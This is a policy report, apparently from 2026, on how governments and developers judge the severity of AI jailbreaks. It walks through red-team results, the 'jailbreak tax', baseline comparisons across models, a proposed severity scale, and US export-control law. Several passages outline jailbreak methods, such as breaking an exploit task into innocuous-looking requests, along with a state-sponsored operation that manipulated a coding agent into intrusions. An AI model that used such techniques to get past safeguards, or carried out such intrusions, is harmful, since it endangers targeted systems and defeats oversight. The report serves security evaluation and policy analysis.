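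One attack, which took 30 hours to find, succeeded on at least six of the eight questions. It arguably meets a looser definition that Cunningham and colleagues quote from earlier work, under which a universal jailbreak consistently succeeds on a majority of the questions in a domain. Whether Anthropic's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the threshold, which an official reading the headline result would not see.

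The choice of red-teamers also mattered. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays people for successful attacks, sent 569,000 queries to an earlier version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found some, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have concluded that nobody could find one.

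In April, UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours and obtained forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model works through a task. Comparing those six hours with the 1,700 for Anthropic's safeguards does not show that Anthropic's were hundreds of times stronger, because the tests differed in subject, attackers and methods. The subject makes a big difference. Davies reported that UK AISI took 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content.

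Measuring a model's general ability is no substitute for attacking it to see how well it resists jailbreaks. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Computing power also makes a difference in this testing, and few outside groups have as much as a large developer. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one processor for about 80 years.

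### Whether the output is correct and useful

In software security, a tester can often check a model's answer by running it. In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6, the model has to write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. The code must make the vulnerable version of the program fail at the expected place. The tester also runs it on the patched version and the latest one to rule out an unrelated crash. These runs show that the flaw is real, but a security expert still has to judge whether an attacker could exploit it.

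Nobody can safely test weapon instructions by following them, so researchers usually ask people or other AI models to grade the text. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in this practice. Judging whether a bomb design would work takes expertise that most human graders lack, and an AI grader may lack it too. Graders also rarely see what the model would have written without its safeguards, so they cannot tell how much the jailbreak damaged the answer.

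StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, had already addressed part of the problem. According to Nikolić and colleagues, Souly's team tested jailbreaks on models without safeguards and found that the techniques lowered scores on a general knowledge test. The benchmark still relied on an AI model to grade the harmful answers.

Nikolić and colleagues avoided subjective grading by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. The loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, is

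(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards.

All the techniques they tested got past the refusals to do mathematics. Some barely reduced the model's accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92%. Cunningham and colleagues also found a difference between two attacks they tried on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, relative drops of 34% and 56%. Each question has four options, so the lower score is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. A grader who counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success would have rated the two attacks equally dangerous.

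The jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve, so it offers little reassurance. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. All four researchers work at Anthropic, and they advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks weaken a model. That assumption would make the company's products look safer, so their finding is more credible than a reassuring one would have been.

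But these were multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology, and officials in June 2026 were worried about long hacking tasks. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a task where the model acts over many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%. An assessor of a cyber jailbreak can't assume either figure applies and has to measure the loss on the task in question.

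Large automated studies can still show whether safeguards fail. Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 different harmful requests and had three AI models review every apparent success. He concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". A panel of three should catch many empty or evasive answers that a single grader would pass. But if none of the three can detect a wrong reagent, their agreement is not evidence that the chemistry is correct.

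### Running the same task on other models

The most important comparison in the Fable 5 case came after the order, when Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic named, even Haiku 4.5, reproduced the single exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing on those tasks that other models did not already offer.

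Anthropic was an interested party, though. It published the comparison on the day the government lifted the controls, without the prompts, outputs or number of runs. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards, but Anthropic does not claim that CAISI repeated the comparison with other models.

The closest thing to outside support came from the security professionals who signed the June 15 open letter. They stated, without documenting a replication, that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported findings. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi 2.7 among their examples. The signatories presumably drew on their daily experience with these models, which is relevant but can't confirm a result on code that hardly any of them had seen.

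There is also some independent evidence about the models in general. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) relays UK AISI's finding that the two models were comparable at this task. That was in May, before the release of Mythos 5, and it did not involve Amazon's tasks, but it makes Anthropic's result for GPT-5.5 easy to believe. Someone with access to Amazon's report could settle the rest fairly easily by rerunning the tasks on the named models, all of which were available without Anthropic's special permission.

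Even a perfect replication would not resolve the officials' main worry. A task that Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The comparison shows that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing unusual, but not what the same technique would have obtained on a harder task. To find that out, a tester would choose tasks that Mythos 5 can do and the other models cannot, and then see whether the technique gets Fable 5 to do them. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the tasks in the report.

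A tester must also decide how much help to give the weaker models. Schneier on Security mentions an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well as Mythos once the user supplied more scaffolding, meaning the instructions and software that guide a model through a task. With bare prompts, the smaller model would presumably have done worse, making the gain from Mythos look larger. Both tests are valid, because an experienced attacker can build the scaffolding and a beginner probably can't. A good assessment therefore includes both and reports the gain for each kind of attacker.

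The date of the comparison also matters. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbroken model that could find it would have given an attacker something no other tool could, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it. An accurate assessment may therefore overstate the gain six months later, if other developers have caught up.

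Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and compared it with GPT-5.5. It found that the newer model could discover serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system. GPT-5.5 also identified the most severe of the flaws, and Irregular rated the newer model as equal or slightly stronger overall. This doesn't make the flaws less dangerous, but it means that restricting GPT-5.6 Sol alone would not have kept the worst of them from someone who could get GPT-5.5 to do the same work.

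### Estimating the time or skill saved

A correct answer that no other model gives may still save an attacker little time, for example if finding the flaw takes an hour and exploiting it takes a month. The most direct way to measure the time saved is to give people a task, let some of them use the model, and compare the results. This is slow and expensive. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in biology, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole sequence of tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared.

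A trial of this size can also miss effects that a government would want to know about, such as a doubling of the number of novices who can carry out dangerous laboratory work. With 153 people in two equal groups, researchers have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase in success from 5% to 20%. If the model doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, they would detect the increase only about one time in five, and they would need more than 400 people in each group to detect it reliably.

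A trial of a jailbreak should give the comparison group access to other public models as well as the internet, because the capability gain is what the jailbreak adds beyond those models. The difference between the groups is then likely to be smaller, so the trial has to be even larger. Cyber tasks are easier to study because participants need computers rather than laboratories, and a few professionals doing timed tasks could produce a rough answer within days. If even that is too slow, an official has to ask experts how long the task would take them with the jailbroken model and with the best public alternative. The experts should estimate each time in hours, with a range, and say which parts of the task they have tried.

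## Grading severity and deciding whether it is a national security threat

The severity of a jailbreak depends only partly on how many hours it saves an attacker. A technique that saves an expert a month of work matters more if it works on many targets, needs little skill and has already spread. In June 2026 developers and governments had no common scale for combining these factors, so Anthropic could call Amazon's finding minor and officials could call it a national security threat without either having to explain what evidence would change their minds.

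In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been preparing with other companies. Its precedent was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the established scale for software flaws. The draft was still in use two months later, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed the draft's four axes.

### How the CJS scale works

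A grader scores the jailbreak on each axis and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What the grader judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond available tools | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
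| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill a working attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. The total of the four scores determines the jailbreak's severity level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

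Adding points makes sense on a scale of this kind if each point multiplies the risk by about the same factor, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. If each point triples the risk, for example, a technique that gains two points because somebody posts it online becomes nine times as serious, even though its output hasn't changed.

This arithmetic fails when a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, because a useless technique stays useless however many people know it. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0. A zero on another axis doesn't end the scoring, because a secret technique can leak, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability can still do great damage if that vulnerability is in an important system.

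Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a web form, is CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials. Almost anyone would grade these two correctly without a scale, so they are little evidence of how well the scale works in disputed cases.

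The total is also a floor. Graders may raise the level if they think the scores understate the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- One output is severe enough to demand a response by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings into something materially worse.

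The first reason makes up for a weakness of adding scores together. A technique that scores 4 on capability gain and 0 on every other axis has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, but the first technique might let an expert break into millions of computers.

Nobody can lower the total, so anyone who wants a low grade has to secure low scores on the axes first. A zero on capability gain would help most. The draft also does not specify who may raise a level when the developer and the government disagree.

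### Why a severity level needs a date

Anthropic grades three versions of its Log4Shell example. In two, the jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, before other tools can, and Anthropic rates the jailbreak as serious. In the third, the model finds the same flaw today, and the severity level drops to CJS-0.

By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave Log4Shell the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). The two scores are compatible because CVSS describes how bad the flaw is for someone whose software contains it, while CJS describes what a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's existing means of finding it. An official needs to know this to avoid mistaking one of the scores for an error when a CJS-0 finding involves a vulnerability rated 10 out of 10.

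FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* also separates the constant qualities of a flaw from those that vary. Base metrics cover qualities that stay the same over time and across users, Threat metrics cover those that change over time, and Environmental metrics cover those specific to one user's systems. The CJS scale doesn't make this separation. Capability gain falls as other tools improve, and discoverability rises as a technique spreads, so a CJS level means little without its date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the same problem with developers' own risk thresholds, since a capability that is advanced today may later be common defensive practice.

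The comparison becomes harder when rival models improve together. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models in the same week, and somebody jailbreaks both. Neither jailbreak adds to what the other provides, so both could score zero on capability gain, even though attackers are much better off than a week before. Graders can avoid this by counting an ability as available only if people can get it without a jailbreak. Anthropic claimed in its June defence that other public models could, without any bypass, find the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed, which would meet this stricter test.

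### The four axes proposed at CNAS

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published Ben Hayum's alternative, which he wrote for the US government to use. It also has four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

Unlocks is close to capability gain. It runs from content that is mild or already available to content that could cause severe harm otherwise out of reach. Universality resembles breadth, but it extends across subjects. A prompt that opened up both hacking and biological weapons would rank at the top for universality, but the CJS scale would count only the hacking because it covers only cyber tasks. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It is lowest when a single sophisticated team has the jailbreak and highest when the exact prompt is public. Diffusion combines discoverability with some of what Anthropic puts under ease of weaponization.

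Depth has no direct counterpart on the CJS scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, lasts through a conversation, or holds while the model carries out a long task by itself. This matters for hacking because a real intrusion takes many steps, and a jailbreak that fails at the second is of limited use. Within days, UK AISI extended its jailbreak of Fable 5 from single exchanges to long tasks, a clear move from the shallow end of Hayum's depth axis to the deep end. A CJS grader would have to record the change indirectly, as a higher score for capability gain or breadth.

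Hayum doesn't score his four axes or combine them into a total. This avoids making a rough judgement look like a measurement, but two agencies could agree on every axis and still disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious. The CJS total has an advantage for a government that has to explain its decisions to a company, because the company can see which score to contest.

### The June finding under each side's assumptions

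Anthropic's draft came out after the export controls ended, so neither side used it in June. Applying it to Amazon's finding gives roughly this result.

| Axis | On Anthropic's assumptions | On the officials' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker public models did the same tasks | Up to 4, because the technique opens a way to Mythos-level ability |
| Breadth | Not counted | Moderate, or high if the technique extends to other tasks |
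| Ease of weaponization | Not counted | Moderate: a simple prompt, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not counted | High: "fix this code" is an ordinary request |
| Level | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

The two sides could agree on the last three axes and still assign grades at opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic would have little reason to deny that the technique was easy to find, since it first publicly described the technique as asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Under the zero rule, admitting this would not weaken its position.

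The rule also makes the result very sensitive to small disagreements. If a third person grading the technique decides that Fable 5 did the work slightly faster than the other models, they might score capability gain as 1 instead of 0. All the points for breadth, ease and discoverability would then count, and the level may jump by more than one step. On most scales, a one-point disagreement changes the result by one step at most. Under this rule, it can determine whether a simple, widely known technique is rated as informational or as needing urgent repair.

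The choice between 0 and 4 depends on whether the grader scores what the jailbreak produced or what it could produce. Anthropic's wording allows either reading. Anthropic defines capability gain by how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which suggests scoring the output, but also refers to the capabilities that the jailbreak unblocks. Its September system card describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find, easy to weaponize and universal "on a high-uplift model", which makes uplift a property of the model. The two readings give the same score for a universal jailbreak, because the technique exposes everything the model can do, but they can give opposite scores for a narrow one like Amazon's.

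The lower score is better supported, because nobody has published a test in which Amazon's technique unlocked something that weaker models could not do. But the officials' assumption was reasonable to test. A grader who had seen only Amazon's easy tasks should have recorded capability gain as 0 for those tasks and unknown for harder ones. The CJS scale would be more useful if it let graders do this.

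Moussouris considered the behaviour both useful and unfixable, and Willison agreed, but on the CJS scale the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise the level. The zero rule probably prevents this, since scoring stops at a zero, but the draft doesn't specify whether graders may still raise the resulting level. If they may, an official who accepted all of Anthropic's scores could call the finding critical anyway.

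By September, most of what was in dispute would no longer have counted as a jailbreak, because Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities and Anthropic's policy permits inputs that demonstrate a flaw. Fable 5.1 would therefore accept Amazon's original request to review code for security issues, which Fable 5 refused. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers because they often lack the source code. Allowing source code searches is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the June finding was harmless, but it is not independent evidence for that claim. If officials were right that such help is dangerous, a jailbreak scale would not measure the danger, because Anthropic now offers the help to everyone without a jailbreak.

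### Whether two graders would agree

Anthropic's post reports no trial in which separate people graded the same jailbreaks. Such a trial is needed because graders who usually agree on each axis may still often differ on at least one. If two graders choose the same score on each axis 80% of the time, independently of the other axes, they will match on all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4). With 90% agreement per axis, they will match 66% of the time. Agreement on the final level should be higher, because some differences will cancel out in the sum or fall within the same level. Agreement will be lowest for jailbreaks whose total is near the boundary between two levels, and for those where one grader sees no capability gain and the other sees a little.

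Findings in the September system card would make a good trial. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in one of them the model had only identified and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and had never shown the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with the help of a less capable model that supplied the critical steps.

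A grader could reasonably give those four sessions low scores for breadth and ease, because each approach was specific to its task and took a lot of manual work. Capability gain is harder to score. Anthropic wrote that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results on their own, which would mean a zero, but a grader who insisted on a measurement rather than a prediction would leave the score open until somebody compared the models. One of the four exploits was for Log4Shell, and reproducing it could show that the testers' method works, but not that the method would help an attacker with a flaw nobody else has found.

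The card gives no CJS level for any of these sessions. It says only that Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This does not show whether the company has found any at the level below, which would still be serious.

Outside testers and developers already disagree about severity in ordinary cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that laboratories listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. This is the testers' account, and testers have a reason to think their findings important. Still, it suggests that even with a shared scale, the two sides would often disagree about a particular axis. That would be an improvement if both sides scored the axes independently before discussing them, and reported their scores and reasons along with the final level. An official could then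 see whether they disagreed about a fact that another test could settle.

### Why severity is not yet a threat

Even if every grader agreed on a jailbreak's severity level, their agreement would not show whether it threatened national security. Software security has dealt with this problem for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an issue of a newsletter for security professionals, explains that CVSS severity scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and what depends on that system. It cites research that found choosing what to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government nevertheless used CVSS scores for years to set repair deadlines for its agencies.

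The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which oversees the defence of civilian federal networks, has since replaced those rules with a decision procedure called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Security teams can also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would require a large record of the techniques attackers use, and much of that record is in developers' private logs.

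The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*, citing Politico, reported in June that the framework under discussion might guide government intervention. A rule requiring the government to restrict any model with a CJS-3 jailbreak would be predictable, but it would repeat the old mistake of treating a technical grade as a complete assessment of the danger.

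The missing parts are easier to see in a rough formula. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile user obtains the jailbreak and uses it before the developer can repair it. Let *D* be the extra damage that user could do, and *L* the loss to defenders and other honest users if the government withdraws the model in the meantime. Withdrawal is worth considering only if

*p* × *D* > *L*,

and even then only if no milder measure would remove most of the danger. The CJS scale provides some information about *D*, through capability gain and breadth, and about *p*, through ease and discoverability. It provides none about *L*. If capability gain is zero, so is *D*, and the jailbreak cannot justify a withdrawal.

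To estimate *p*, an analyst has to know who the adversaries are and what they want. Technical features alone can mislead. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage operation in which the attackers had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into targets around the world. The operation used 30 of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. Many medium-risk attackers use about as many, but Anthropic, using its own scoring method, gave the operation the maximum risk score of 100. The technique count did not reflect how much of the work the model was doing with little human help.

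Developers do have some of this knowledge. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such records show who has misused one company's models and how, but they contain much less information about groups that went undetected or used other companies' models. An account's activity also doesn't necessarily reveal which government, if any, gave the orders.

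*D* depends on the targets as well as the model. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is entirely different from using the same jailbreak on a model that controls a company's live systems. Testers also cannot reproduce every target. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that safe tests cannot perfectly imitate classified networks, military systems or real crises. A jailbroken model that finds only old, well-known flaws may be harmless to a bank that repairs its software every week but dangerous to a water company that hasn't done so for years. Whoever judges the threat needs to know how many important systems are as out of date as the water company's.

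A shutdown also weakens security by depriving defenders of the tool, and that loss belongs in the same calculation. Anthropic quotes the US government's long-standing view that responsibly disclosing a new vulnerability is nearly always in the national interest. That view concerns telling a manufacturer about a flaw so that it can fix the flaw, and does not settle whether everyone should have a tool that finds flaws, because an attacker who finds one will not report it. But it does mean that every week without the tool leaves some flaws undiscovered by people who would have fixed them, so officials who count only the attacks they prevent will overestimate the benefit of a shutdown.

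### What classified information could add

The government may know things about *p* and *D* that no developer can find out. Intercepted messages might show that a foreign service already has the technique, or has been looking for exactly the help it provides. Officials may know that an important network runs software with a weakness that the jailbroken model can find. They may also know of a flaw that the public does not, and explaining why a particular output alarmed them would reveal it. Each of these would be a good reason to act faster than the public evidence seemed to warrant, and to say little about why. A developer that sees only its own model and users should not assume that officials are overreacting because it cannot see their reasons.

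Outsiders cannot check a judgment based on secret evidence. An official with strong evidence and an official with none can both say that the evidence is secret, so that statement alone should not change anyone's opinion very much. Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. If an analyst has misread the word "exploit", or has wrongly assumed that only one model can do a task, the engineers who would notice the error never see the analysis.

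The public record gives limited support for the idea that secret evidence decided the June case. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner", appealing to the source's reputation. Anthropic had the partner's report and gave a copy to Moussouris. The suspicion that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos could well have rested on intelligence, but it concerned access to a different model, so grading Amazon's technique could not have confirmed or dispelled it. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique and made several voluntary commitments. Those steps would be a weak remedy if officials had secret proof that the underlying capability was in hostile hands, though they may have received other assurances in private.

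Secrecy also does not justify withholding the whole case. An adversary's intentions do not affect whether public models can do the same task, so the government could publish that baseline comparison, or at least show it to the developer, without revealing what it knows about adversaries. If the tasks themselves would reveal a secret flaw, people with security clearances would have to run them on rival models and check the result.

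## What export-control staff are trained to judge

BIS staff spend most of their time deciding who may receive American goods and technology. They ask what an item is, where it is going and what the recipient will do with it. Asking those questions helps them judge whether a hostile user could exploit a jailbreak, but not whether the jailbreak works reliably or gives that user anything new.

### From classification to licence

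An export decision normally begins with classification. The Commerce Control List sorts controlled items into ten categories, such as electronics, and five product groups, such as materials and software. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of BIS, explains that basic commercial items generally need no licence unless they are destined for an embargoed country, a prohibited user or a prohibited use. For many controlled items, an engineer can settle the classification from the specifications, for instance by using a chip's data sheet to calculate whether it exceeds a performance threshold.

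If the item needs a licence, the exporter applies for one and names the recipient and the intended use. BIS screens the application against its watch lists and may inspect the foreign buyer before approving anything. Its engineers and licensing officers evaluate the case, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case can go through four stages:

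1. The Operating Committee, with a chair from Commerce and members from the reviewing departments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's non-proliferation centre also attend, without a vote.
2. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy.
3. The Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy.
4. The president.

BIS also takes advice on new technologies from technical advisory committees, which recommend where to set the thresholds. Their members come from industry, universities and government. The committee on emerging technology first met in May 2020 and has met about once a quarter since. Moussouris sits on the information systems committee, so the Commerce Department already had a formal channel to the expert Anthropic consulted in June. Press accounts of the decision do not mention any of these committees.

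Part of export-control staff's ordinary work resembles a baseline comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025) lists the analysis of "foreign availability" among the bureau's tasks, which means finding out whether foreign suppliers already offer the same thing. Restricting an American machine tool achieves little if China can buy an equally good one elsewhere. An official used to this reasoning would see at once why it mattered that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, by Anthropic's account, found the same flaws as Fable 5. But comparing models on a new task requires someone to run them, while officials can often compare machine tools from published specifications.

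### The people who do this work

BIS had 585 funded positions at the end of fiscal year 2024, of which 52 were vacant.

| Unit | Funded positions, 2024 | Main work | Kinds of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 218 | Licences, classification, new controls, investigations of imports | Engineers, licensing officers, analysts |
| Export Enforcement | 247 | Investigating violations, checking foreign buyers | Special agents, enforcement analysts, officers posted abroad |
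| Management and Policy Coordination | 120 | Leadership, and protection of communications supply chains | Policy officials, and investigators who analyse hardware and software |

Export Administration, where most of the technical judgement takes place, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of licence applications BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. More than half of the bureau's new positions went to the supply-chain office.

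The best source on the technical staff is the 2026 budget request, which lists 33 people who decide whether particular items needed a licence, in support of about 150 criminal investigators. BIS asked for at least 19 more, described as engineers, chemists and biologists, to make such decisions and testify in criminal cases. These specialists can explain to a court what a piece of equipment does and why a foreign weapons programme would want it.

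The public staffing documents examined here don't list anyone at BIS whose job is to test AI models or attack their safeguards. The supply-chain office comes closest because it analyses software and considers cybersecurity threats. Some of its staff may well have relevant skills, but the office's current main task is to keep Chinese and Russian technology out of cars.

BIS is asking for many more people, mostly investigators. Its enacted budget for fiscal 2026 is $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026), and for 2027 it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, 2026). Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He also requested 38 positions for specialised engineers and technical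 experts, about a tenth as many as the new enforcement posts. BIS says these experts would support enforcement cases, so it might not gain anyone to test AI models even if the request is fully funded.

Nobody outside BIS can say how many experienced people it has lost. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter published by the committee (2026) that the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff. She asked how many employees had left BIS since January 2025, so she evidently had no separate figure for it. GAO found that BIS had made no comprehensive long-term workforce plan since 2016 and could not document how it decided the number of positions to request each year. This makes it hard to tell whether BIS ever considered hiring model testers and decided against it.

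### The letter of June 12

Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a named item now needs an export licence, without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment. The letters usually concern particular customers in China, so the seller knows whom to stop supplying. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person worldwide.

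Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the rule on military-intelligence users described earlier, which applies only to certain countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence. But they objected to the letter's scope, and could find no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

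The letter was also unusual in treating an AI model as the controlled item. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer. In export law, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

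In theory, Anthropic could have applied for a licence through BIS's ordinary online portal, as Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes. But the licensing process is designed for exporters who can name the recipient and the intended use, and Anthropic could do neither for the general public. The process was also slow, taking an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to Warren's letter. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days.

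### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The global shutdown followed from the deemed-export rule. If a company in Texas gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to India. Because the rule is based on the engineer's nationality, Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking connections from abroad.

Many users also reach Anthropic's models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee may use a model through an internal tool or an automated agent that sends it requests. Anthropic would then see the customer's account but not necessarily the person behind the request. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect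 data on citizenship and nationality. With that information, it might be able to comply with a similar order without cutting off American users.

Lawyers disagree about whether using a model counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. BIS said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks that power now.

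The government's best reply may be distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* acknowledges that this can transfer abilities to a foreign developer, but responds by comparing it to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because distillation may be much cheaper than rebuilding a large program by hand.

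Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would suit a jailbreak better, because officials would have to examine what the model had produced. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a clause that also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic already knew who its staff and its Mythos 5 partners were, so Lutnick could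 probably have written similar exemptions into the first letter.

### Which reviews the law required

At the July 14 hearing, Kessler confirmed that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). An "is informed" letter needs no formal approval from State, Defense or Energy. The Commerce Department can therefore stop the worldwide use of an AI model by itself, even though those departments can argue for weeks over an application to export a laser. Skipping review makes sense when BIS learns that a sensitive shipment is about to leave for a military laboratory and has no time for four stages of review. But a mistaken letter does far more damage when it withdraws a public product from everyone than when it stops one shipment.

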